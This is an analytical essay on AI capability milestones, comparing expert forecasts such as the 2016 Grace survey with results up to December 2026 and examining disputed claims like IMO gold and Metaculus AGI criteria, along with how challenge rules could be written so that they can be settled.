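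The last task has the best test. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers, from different areas, that rely on results already in formal libraries. The AI has to translate all 20 correctly. Current models seem able to do this, given the formal proofs they produced in 2026. But if a system missed the main theorem as often as OpenAI's October code did, in about 38 cases out of 290, it would translate all 20 correctly only 6 percent of the time. A system that tried to state the main theorem every time would probably do much better.

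In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Brundage's chance now looks more like 40 percent, because progress in 2026 was faster than most people expected and the panel only has to find that a task is feasible.

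### Would only a general system pass?

All these tests are based on the premise that no narrow program could pass them. People once believed the same about chess and were badly wrong. In 1958, Newell and colleagues took chess to be close to the core of human thought. According to MIRI, the statistician I. J. Good still thought in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence. But as Adams and colleagues point out, Deep Blue could only play chess unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

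Newell and colleagues had acknowledged that they might be wrong. They wrote that there could be a trick for playing chess that worked very well but was as different from human thought as the wheel is from legs. They saw no sign of one, but searching millions of positions a second turned out to be such a trick. In 2013 MIRI suspected that driverless cars used a similar trick, since they relied on precise maps that an AI researcher in the 1960s might not have thought of.

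The usual reply is that a university degree or a working life involves many different tasks, and a trick works for only one. This is a good reply for Nilsson's test, because nobody could find a separate trick for each of thousands of jobs. But the "Kludge AI" that MIRI gives as an example, a large bundle of narrow programs, might handle any list of tasks its builders had seen in advance. It would fail at a job invented later, so examiners should choose the tasks after the developers have finished the system.

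The reply is much weaker for tests with a single goal. A program that could only find cheap products and buy advertisements might earn Suleyman's million without being able to read a novel. A generally intelligent system could also fail these tests. Most people would lose the $100,000, and hardly anyone could have derived general relativity in 1911, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

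The chess objection fits today's models less well than it fitted Deep Blue. GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, mastered nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games and translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, so it is not a one-task machine. Its successor then ran five businesses and made no sales. *Position* (2023), a paper that reviews nine definitions and tests of AGI, recommends measuring performance, generality and autonomy separately. That suits these results better than a single pass or fail, because models now do well on a wide range of tasks that people set them, but much worse when they have to decide for themselves what to do next.

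## What experts predicted for fixed lists of milestones

Marcus and Brundage fixed their ten tasks in advance, but nobody has judged them yet. An older and longer list, from 2016, is easier to score. That year Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI could do each of 32 tasks, including folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a bestselling novel. Machines have since clearly done about 12 of them.

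Like Reddy's 1988 goals, the list still includes tasks machines have mastered, so it can show how often such targets are met. Each task also has a forecast date, which shows whether the experts expected it too early or too late.

### How the surveys worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) responded. Between 24 and 52 of them gave dates for each task. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and again in October 2023. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues expanded the search to six publication venues, offered a $50 reward and got 2,778 responses (15 percent). The 39 tasks on the 2023 list were the original 32 and seven others, such as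 wiring a new house and solving a long-standing mathematical problem.

The surveys asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until the task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

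Giving a number of years and giving probabilities are two ways of describing the same belief, but they produced very different answers. In 2023 the survey also asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave a number of years predicted even odds of this within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities predicted even odds within 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

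Rewording the target changed the forecast even more. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047, but did not reach the same chance for all occupations until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

### The 2016 list in December 2026

Nobody appears to have scored the whole list against 2026 results, so all the statuses below are estimates, although several rest on well-known results. A task counts as met only if a machine seems to have done it. This is stricter than the surveys' own condition, because a laboratory may be able to do something it has never tried. A related survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), avoided this difficulty by asking when milestones would be "achieved and made public".

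On this basis, machines have met 12 of the 32 tasks and a narrower form of five others. Two appear to be open, and 13 are unclear. The forecast year is the year by which the 2016 respondents, taken together, gave a task a 50% chance of being met.

| Task | Forecast | Estimated status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met in 2019 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals |
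| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Met in 2020 | DeepMind's Agent57 did so on the standard 57 games |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Met by about 2023 | Chatbots do this routinely |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in 2025 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Narrower form | Robots fold, but apparently not at that speed |
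| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen | 2022 | Narrower form | AlphaStar reached the top league using data from the game |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Narrower form | Robot arms have built small, simple models |
| Match a novice at a random computer game within 10 minutes | 2028 | Narrower form | Models learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, which wait for each move |
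| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Narrower form | People mostly chose the problems |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Apparently open | No known win |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | Apparently open | No known attempt at full strength |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 2028 | Unclear | A fast sprint doesn't settle a longer race |
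| Write a story good enough for the bestseller list | 2049 | Unclear | Sales also depend on fame and marketing |

The other eight successes are translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, transcribing speech in a noisy place, recognising an object after seeing one picture of it, showing a filmed scene from a new angle, writing simple algorithms in Python, and answering three kinds of factual question.

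It is unclear whether AI can do some of the tasks, because nobody seems to have run the right test. One requires a program to handle telephone banking as well as human staff, without annoying customers more than they do. Other tasks set conditions that no longer suit the way developers build AI. One is to sort pictures of objects that the system has never seen into groups, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen nearly every kind of object.

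In 2016 the researchers gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. Machines have clearly met 10 of those 20, and it is uncertain whether they have met another six. If the forecasts were well calibrated, machines should have met somewhat more than half of the 20 by now, so the researchers did reasonably well overall.

The experts did much worse at predicting the order in which tasks would be achieved. They expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before a program matched the best students in the Putnam contest, but the Putnam result came first, about 25 years earlier than forecast. None of the three tasks that need a robot body has clearly been achieved, although the forecast dates for two of them have passed.

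Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem from a list such as the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof less than three years after the survey. The proof may not meet the survey's exact wording, which allows no human input after the AI receives the list, because OpenAI's researchers moved ideas between groups of agents. But on any sensible reading, this forecast was wrong too, by more than two decades.

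### Forecasts since 2024

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a panel that answers new questions every month, which can show how quickly experts change their minds in a way that a survey every few years cannot. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry, and the institute compares their answers with the general public's.

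Experts often disagree too widely for an average to represent their views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. One common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. If the 2026 proofs count as a solution, a forecast of 81 percent scores 0.04 and one of 30 percent scores 0.49.

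In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, who had joined the institute's panel, scored 18 months of forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most people had expected too little:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
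| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

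The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd was more optimistic than most on both tests in the table, but he gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He had assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would fall back halfway to the older, slower trend. He had also misread low scores. Scores on these tests tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a test can look hopeless until shortly before models master it.

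Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75 percent. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

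These newer records cover software, mathematics and money, and none of the measures in Todd's table involves a robot. They give good reason to expect faster progress on tasks a model can do on a computer, but they don't show that the 2016 survey's physical tasks will soon be achieved.

### A rough yearly rate

The 2016 list gives a rough hazard, the chance that an open target falls within a year. All 32 tasks were open in mid-2016, and 10.5 years later 20 were not clearly met. If h is the yearly hazard, and it stayed the same throughout, then

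(1 − h)^10.5 = 20 ÷ 32,

which gives h ≈ 4.4 percent. But the answer depends heavily on how the doubtful cases count:

| What counts as fallen | Tasks fallen | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear successes only | 12 of 32 | 4.4% |
| Clear successes, leaving the unclear tasks out altogether | 12 of 19 | 9% |
| Clear successes and 6 of the 13 unclear tasks | 18 of 32 | 8% |
| Clear successes and all the unclear tasks | 25 of 32 | 13% |
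| Everything except the two open tasks | 30 of 32 | 23% |

The last row is too generous, because a robot that folds slowly does not meet the survey's requirements. The first row is probably too strict, since a large laboratory could surely do several of the unclear tasks if it tried. About 8 percent seems the fairest single rate, though anything from 4 to 13 percent is defensible.

That figure averages over a decade in which AI changed greatly, and the current rate may be higher. Of the seven tasks that joined the list later, coding agents can almost certainly do three: build a website that takes payments, fine-tune a language model, and find and patch a security flaw in popular software. Three out of seven in just over three years is about 16 percent a year. But seven tasks is a very small sample, and the survey's respondents had expected AI to do all three within a few years.

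### How far the lists can be trusted

The rate does not apply directly to the famous challenges. Grace's team developed its questions in interviews with researchers, who naturally think about problems that the field is working on or might soon reach. The team did not include a football match against the World Cup winners. The rate would be lower for a list of more distant goals and much higher for a list of next year's benchmarks.

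Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether many milestones have been met, as the 13 unclear tasks show. For example, a song "good enough" for the Top 40 could fail to enter the chart, and a famous singer could get there with a bad one.

Most of the people contacted never answered, and they may have held different views. Grace and colleagues found that people who responded in 2016 were broadly similar to a sample of those who did not, although the respondents had fewer citations and had spent less time in the field. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But neither citations nor experience had a significant effect on when respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task, so a shortage of senior researchers probably did not distort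 that forecast much.

The forecasts were unstable. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which experts gave even odds that machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The dates for individual tasks moved by only one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. But the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those made in 2016 and found that 15 of the dates had moved later.

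Part of that delay may come from the method. The later surveys kept every 2016 task, including any that machines had already done, and the fitted curves can only produce dates after the survey. The 2016 forecast for poker was 2020, and a program beat top professionals in 2019, but the curves in the 2023 survey could still only produce a future date for it.

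## Disputed results and criteria that changed

The status of 13 tasks on the 2016 list is unclear, mostly because nobody has run the right test. Sometimes, though, somebody has run a test and informed people still disagree about whether the machine passed. They can disagree about five things:

| What people dispute | Example |
|---|---|
| How much of the task the machine did | NooK beat bridge champions at declarer play, without bidding or defending |
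| What help it had | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |
| What evidence its makers showed | Figure released one video of a robot using a coffee machine |
| Who had the authority to judge | The University of Reading declared that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test |
| Whether the condition changed afterwards | When closed models reached Olympiad gold, some people wanted to drop a rule requiring open ones |

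A single result can be disputed on several of these grounds. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems in a test called First Proof, which required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. OpenAI's models worked on the problems for a week alongside human experts. The Sociable reports that this collaboration drew scrutiny, and that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of six proofs.

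### One gold medal, three sets of rules

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for students under 20. They get three problems a day for two days, with 4.5 hours each day. A complete solution earns 7 points, so the maximum is 42. The score needed for gold changes from year to year.

In 2019 a group of researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, to "build an AI that can win a gold medal in the competition". They also proposed stricter rules:

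- The AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof in Lean, which the kernel must be able to check within 10 minutes.
- It has 4.5 hours for each set of problems, with unlimited computing power but no internet.
- It gets no partial credit.
- It must be open source, easy to reproduce, and public before the first day of the contest.

Four complete solutions earn 28 points, one short of the gold cutoff in both 2024 and 2026. A student could earn the missing point with a useful first step on a fifth problem, but under the third rule a machine would have to solve that problem completely.

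The trading firm XTX Markets then launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize in November 2023. *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches* offers $5 million to the first publicly shared model that enters an approved competition and performs at a standard equivalent to IMO gold. The AIMO Prize design principles require the model to read the problems as students do and write solutions that an expert panel can mark, so it does not need Lean. Its developers must share it publicly by the time the prize is awarded.

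The third set of rules appeared with the results. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, for 35 points. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), lists the conditions as two 4.5-hour sessions, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language.

IMO coordinators, the officials who mark the students' work, also marked Google DeepMind's answers (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI was not an official entrant and had former medallists mark its answers. The difference in judges mattered because 35 was exactly the gold cutoff, so one lost point would have meant silver. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a clean, standard proof is quick to mark, but a proof with a gap needs an agreed ruling on how many points to deduct. OpenAI published its proofs,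 and nobody appears to have found a serious mistake in them.

Even official marking covers only the models' proofs. According to SpaceDaily, the IMO president warned that the organisers could not check how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them.

The year before, DeepMind had come closer to the 2019 rules in one respect, because AlphaProof, which handled the algebra and number theory, wrote its proofs in Lean. DeepMind's systems solved four problems, and the company had two prominent mathematicians mark the work (Google DeepMind, 2024). But one problem took three days. In the forum thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal with that much time, since students would also solve more problems if they had three days.

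Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the Chinese social media company's model got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 students got one, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. RedNote said that it allowed no human intervention and that the IMO's organisers marked its answers.

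RedNote promised to release its model "in the near future". A release after the contest is too late for the Grand Challenge but could still satisfy the AIMO Prize's sharing rule.

| Version of the task | Declared | Age | Best result | Status in December 2026 | Progress class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a gold-medal score, by any method | 2019 | 6 years when met | 35 in 2025; 42 in 2026 | Met in July 2025 | Steady progress on a fixed measure |
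| IMO Grand Challenge with its proposed rules | 2019 | 7 years | No known qualifying entry | Apparently open | Only a narrower form met |
| AIMO grand prize | 2023 | 3 years | No known qualifying entry | Apparently unawarded | Only a narrower form met |

Machines have shown the ability, but they haven't met the Grand Challenge's full conditions or won the prize. A headline about "IMO gold" could refer to any of the three.

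The missing conditions no longer look technically difficult. The start-up Harmonic announced in 2025 that its system had solved five of that year's problems in Lean, but the system was closed. Open models may also be good enough. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30 on the 2026 problems. This evidence is weak because an AI judge marked the proofs, the score combines the best of several attempts, and it is only one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

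Somebody also has to organise a qualifying attempt. In July 2025, just after that year's IMO exams, Rute (2025) noted that anyone could run open Lean models on the problems, but thought the expense and complication would put people off. The IMO had asked OpenAI about taking part in a Lean version. Willison quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

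The AIMO organisers are more active. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) reports over 4,000 teams and more than $2.5 million in prizes in the 2026 round. In June the organisers launched a contest with six IMO-style problems and expert marking, conditions much like those for the grand prize. The contest allows only models built on three "fully open" families, which excludes DeepSeek (AIMO Prize, 2026). There is perhaps a 50 percent chance that somebody wins the grand prize in 2027, and a 40 percent chance that an open system meets the Grand Challenge at that summer's Olympiad.

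### Who wanted to change the Olympiad rules?

In July 2025 some Lean users discussed whether the laboratories' results should count for the Grand Challenge (Thaman and Buzzard, 2025). One argued that the rules had never been official and that the intention was only to have verifiable and reproducible methods. Buzzard, a member of the committee behind the challenge, replied that the intent was "absolutely" to require theorem provers and open source. Kunvar Thaman objected to waiving agreed criteria after the event.

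Buzzard and Thaman have the better case. The conditions were on the website, and the discussion *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (Renshaw, 2023) had already considered that a proprietary system might win gold without qualifying. But the committee was partly to blame for the confusion, since on its website it called the rules "only a preliminary proposal" and did not say who would declare a winner.

Here, people impressed by the machines wanted to make the criteria easier to meet, although the usual accusation is that sceptics make them harder.

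### Has Metaculus's general AI arrived?

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions, both from 2020, about when a general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Each question has a list of conditions, and a single system must meet all of them. The weaker question lists tasks that a typical college-educated person could supposedly do easily. Our World in Data (2023) reproduces the weaker question's wording, and *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises both sets of criteria.

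| Question | Condition | Likely status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test that would win the Loebner silver medal | Disputed |
| Weakly general AI | Score 90 percent on a robust Winograd test | Met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages | Score reached; limit on training data in doubt |
| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with under 100 hours of play | No known qualifying run |
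| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio | No known attempt |
| General AI | Assemble a detailed model car | Apparently open |
| General AI | Average 90 percent on a test of 57 subjects, with at least 75 percent in each | Average reached; every subject uncertain |
| General AI | Solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably feasible |

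A Winograd question asks what a word refers to. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" must refer to the trophy.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, argued that machines had met three of the four weaker conditions, all but the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. But the question requires a single model to meet all the conditions, and he named three. GPT-3 also scored only about 78 percent on Winogrande, the harder Winograd test suggested in the question.

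The Turing test condition is open to interpretation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute chats with ordinary participants, but that doesn't show it could "reliably" fool determined judges. A judge might expose a commercial model by asking for something its maker forbids, although this would reflect the maker's policy more than the model's intelligence.

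The question's SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but a model trained on much of the web has very likely seen more. Laboratories rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to check. Enforcing the limit could therefore disqualify the most capable models, but relaxing it would mean ignoring part of the question's text.

Supporters of resolving the weaker question can argue that the Atari run is a formality, because the question was meant to record when fairly general AI arrived and current models do much harder things than its four tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, won NetHack and learned dozens of unfamiliar games.

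The opposing argument is that people made forecasts about the conditions as written. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a related prediction market, one trader bet against success because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system. On this view, that trader should not lose just because others later decided those conditions were unimportant. The game may also be a real obstacle, because a player who jumps a moment too late dies, whereas NetHack and the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for each move.

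The weaker question should stay open until one system has attempted all four tasks. A lab could probably arrange this within a few weeks, but Metaculus would first have to rule on the training data.

The stronger question is also flawed, because its 57-subject test contains errors. In 2024, researchers found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined, so a model that knows virology perfectly might score below 75 percent. The question can be resolved by a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of its author and two AI experts, according to Manifold Markets' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. That panel could allow for faulty virology questions, but it could hardly waive the requirement that the system build the car.

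Neither question appears to have resolved by December 2026, when both were six years old. Both belong to the class "only a narrower form met". The weaker question has perhaps a 40 percent chance of resolving in 2027, and the stronger one perhaps 5 percent.

### The complaint about moving finishing lines

Many AI researchers complain that whenever a machine does something impressive, critics decide that it did not require intelligence after all. The writer Pamela McCorduck described this pattern in her history of the field, and people now call it the "AI effect". The argument runs roughly as follows:

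1. Critics say that a task requires intelligence.
2. A machine does the task.
3. The critics say that the task never required intelligence, and name a harder one.
4. Nothing changed their minds except the machine's success.
5. They would do this after any success, so their verdicts are no evidence about whether machines are intelligent.

The first and third steps have to involve the same people. If one philosopher says that chess requires intelligence and another later says that it doesn't, neither has changed their criterion. One of the best documented claims that chess was close to the core of thought came from Newell and his colleagues, who were building AI rather than criticising it.

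The claim that a machine met a challenge is false if it met only a narrower form of the task. If a robot makes coffee with a pod machine in a laboratory, a critic who still wants to see one make coffee in a stranger's house is asking for the original task.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. People also learned that Deep Blue had won at chess by a method that was little use for anything else, which is a reason to revise one's view of what chess measures.

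The fifth step doesn't follow from the first four, because a critic who proposes a new test purely out of stubbornness may still propose a good one.

The complaint has some force, though, as reactions to the 2025 Olympiad results show. Marcus argued in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that contest skills are far from the most important ones in research. The article also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. A year later, a model helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced one, and the maintainers of Lean certified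 it as correct. Litt's answer has held up better than the article's dismissal because he added that the remaining obstacles might be solved soon.

Both were right that contest problems differ from research, but wrong to infer from this that research would take machines much longer.

### When it is right to replace a test

A test stands in for an ability that is harder to observe. If people discover that a system can pass without that ability, they can defend changing the test.

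Suppose that half the systems entered for a test have the ability it is meant to detect. Of these, 95 percent pass, along with 5 percent of the systems without the ability. A system that passes then has a 95 percent chance of having the ability. Now suppose developers find a trick that lets 60 percent of the systems without the ability pass. The chance that a passing system has the ability falls to 61 percent, and it makes sense to look for a better test.

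But this reasoning requires evidence of a trick. Anyone who infers a trick just because a machine passed has assumed that no machine could have the ability, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

The best sign that a criterion was revised honestly is that the new version was published before the next result. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* set out what different outcomes would mean, and noted that the best general models could already solve two of six problems on a similar American contest. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, while the sixth was far harder. This conclusion sounds less like an excuse because Epoch AI had explained its approach in advance.

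Someone who revises a test honestly lets the old result stand. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, introduced ARC-AGI-2 without withdrawing o3's score on the first version. An objection to a result should also be testable. If a machine passed only because of a trick, it should fail a new test on which the trick doesn't work. If it passes, the critic should give up the objection. A critic who responds with a new objection every time is probably trying to avoid accepting the result.

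First Proof tightened its rules after its first round, in which companies ran their own systems and nobody could verify how much people had helped. For the second round, the organisers required public models with open-source harnesses, ran all the tests themselves and had 30 mathematicians assess the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to these terms. Between them, the systems answered six or seven of the ten problems essentially correctly. The stricter rules reduced the number of entrants but removed most of the argument about human help.

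### Writing a condition that people can settle

A challenge is much easier to resolve if it has a dated text, a named judge, limits on help and a list of required evidence. The IMO Grand Challenge has clear limits on help but no named judge. The AIMO Prize requires "a standard equivalent to a gold medal" and lets its expert judges decide what exact score that means.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate contest for students, did better in 2026 by publishing rules for AI entrants that cover evaluation, ranking and the publication of results (IOAI, 2026). Registered companies receive the tasks when the students start. Each company may propose one representative for the jury, which could be awkward, but the contest's committee and board make the binding decisions about organisations.

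The Olympiad challenge could be restated in a few lines:

The challenge, published on 15 January 2027, requires an open-source system to reach the official gold score by the end of 2028 at an IMO that begins after the system's release. The system receives the organisers' Lean statements and works offline, without human input, for up to 4.5 hours on each set of three problems. The Lean kernel checks the proofs. A named committee of three reruns the system from its public files, then publishes the logs and its decision within 60 days.

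The date prevents anyone from adjusting the text to fit a result. The organisers' statements stop entrants from translating a problem into an easier one. The rerun takes some computing time, but nobody has to take the developer's word that no human helped.
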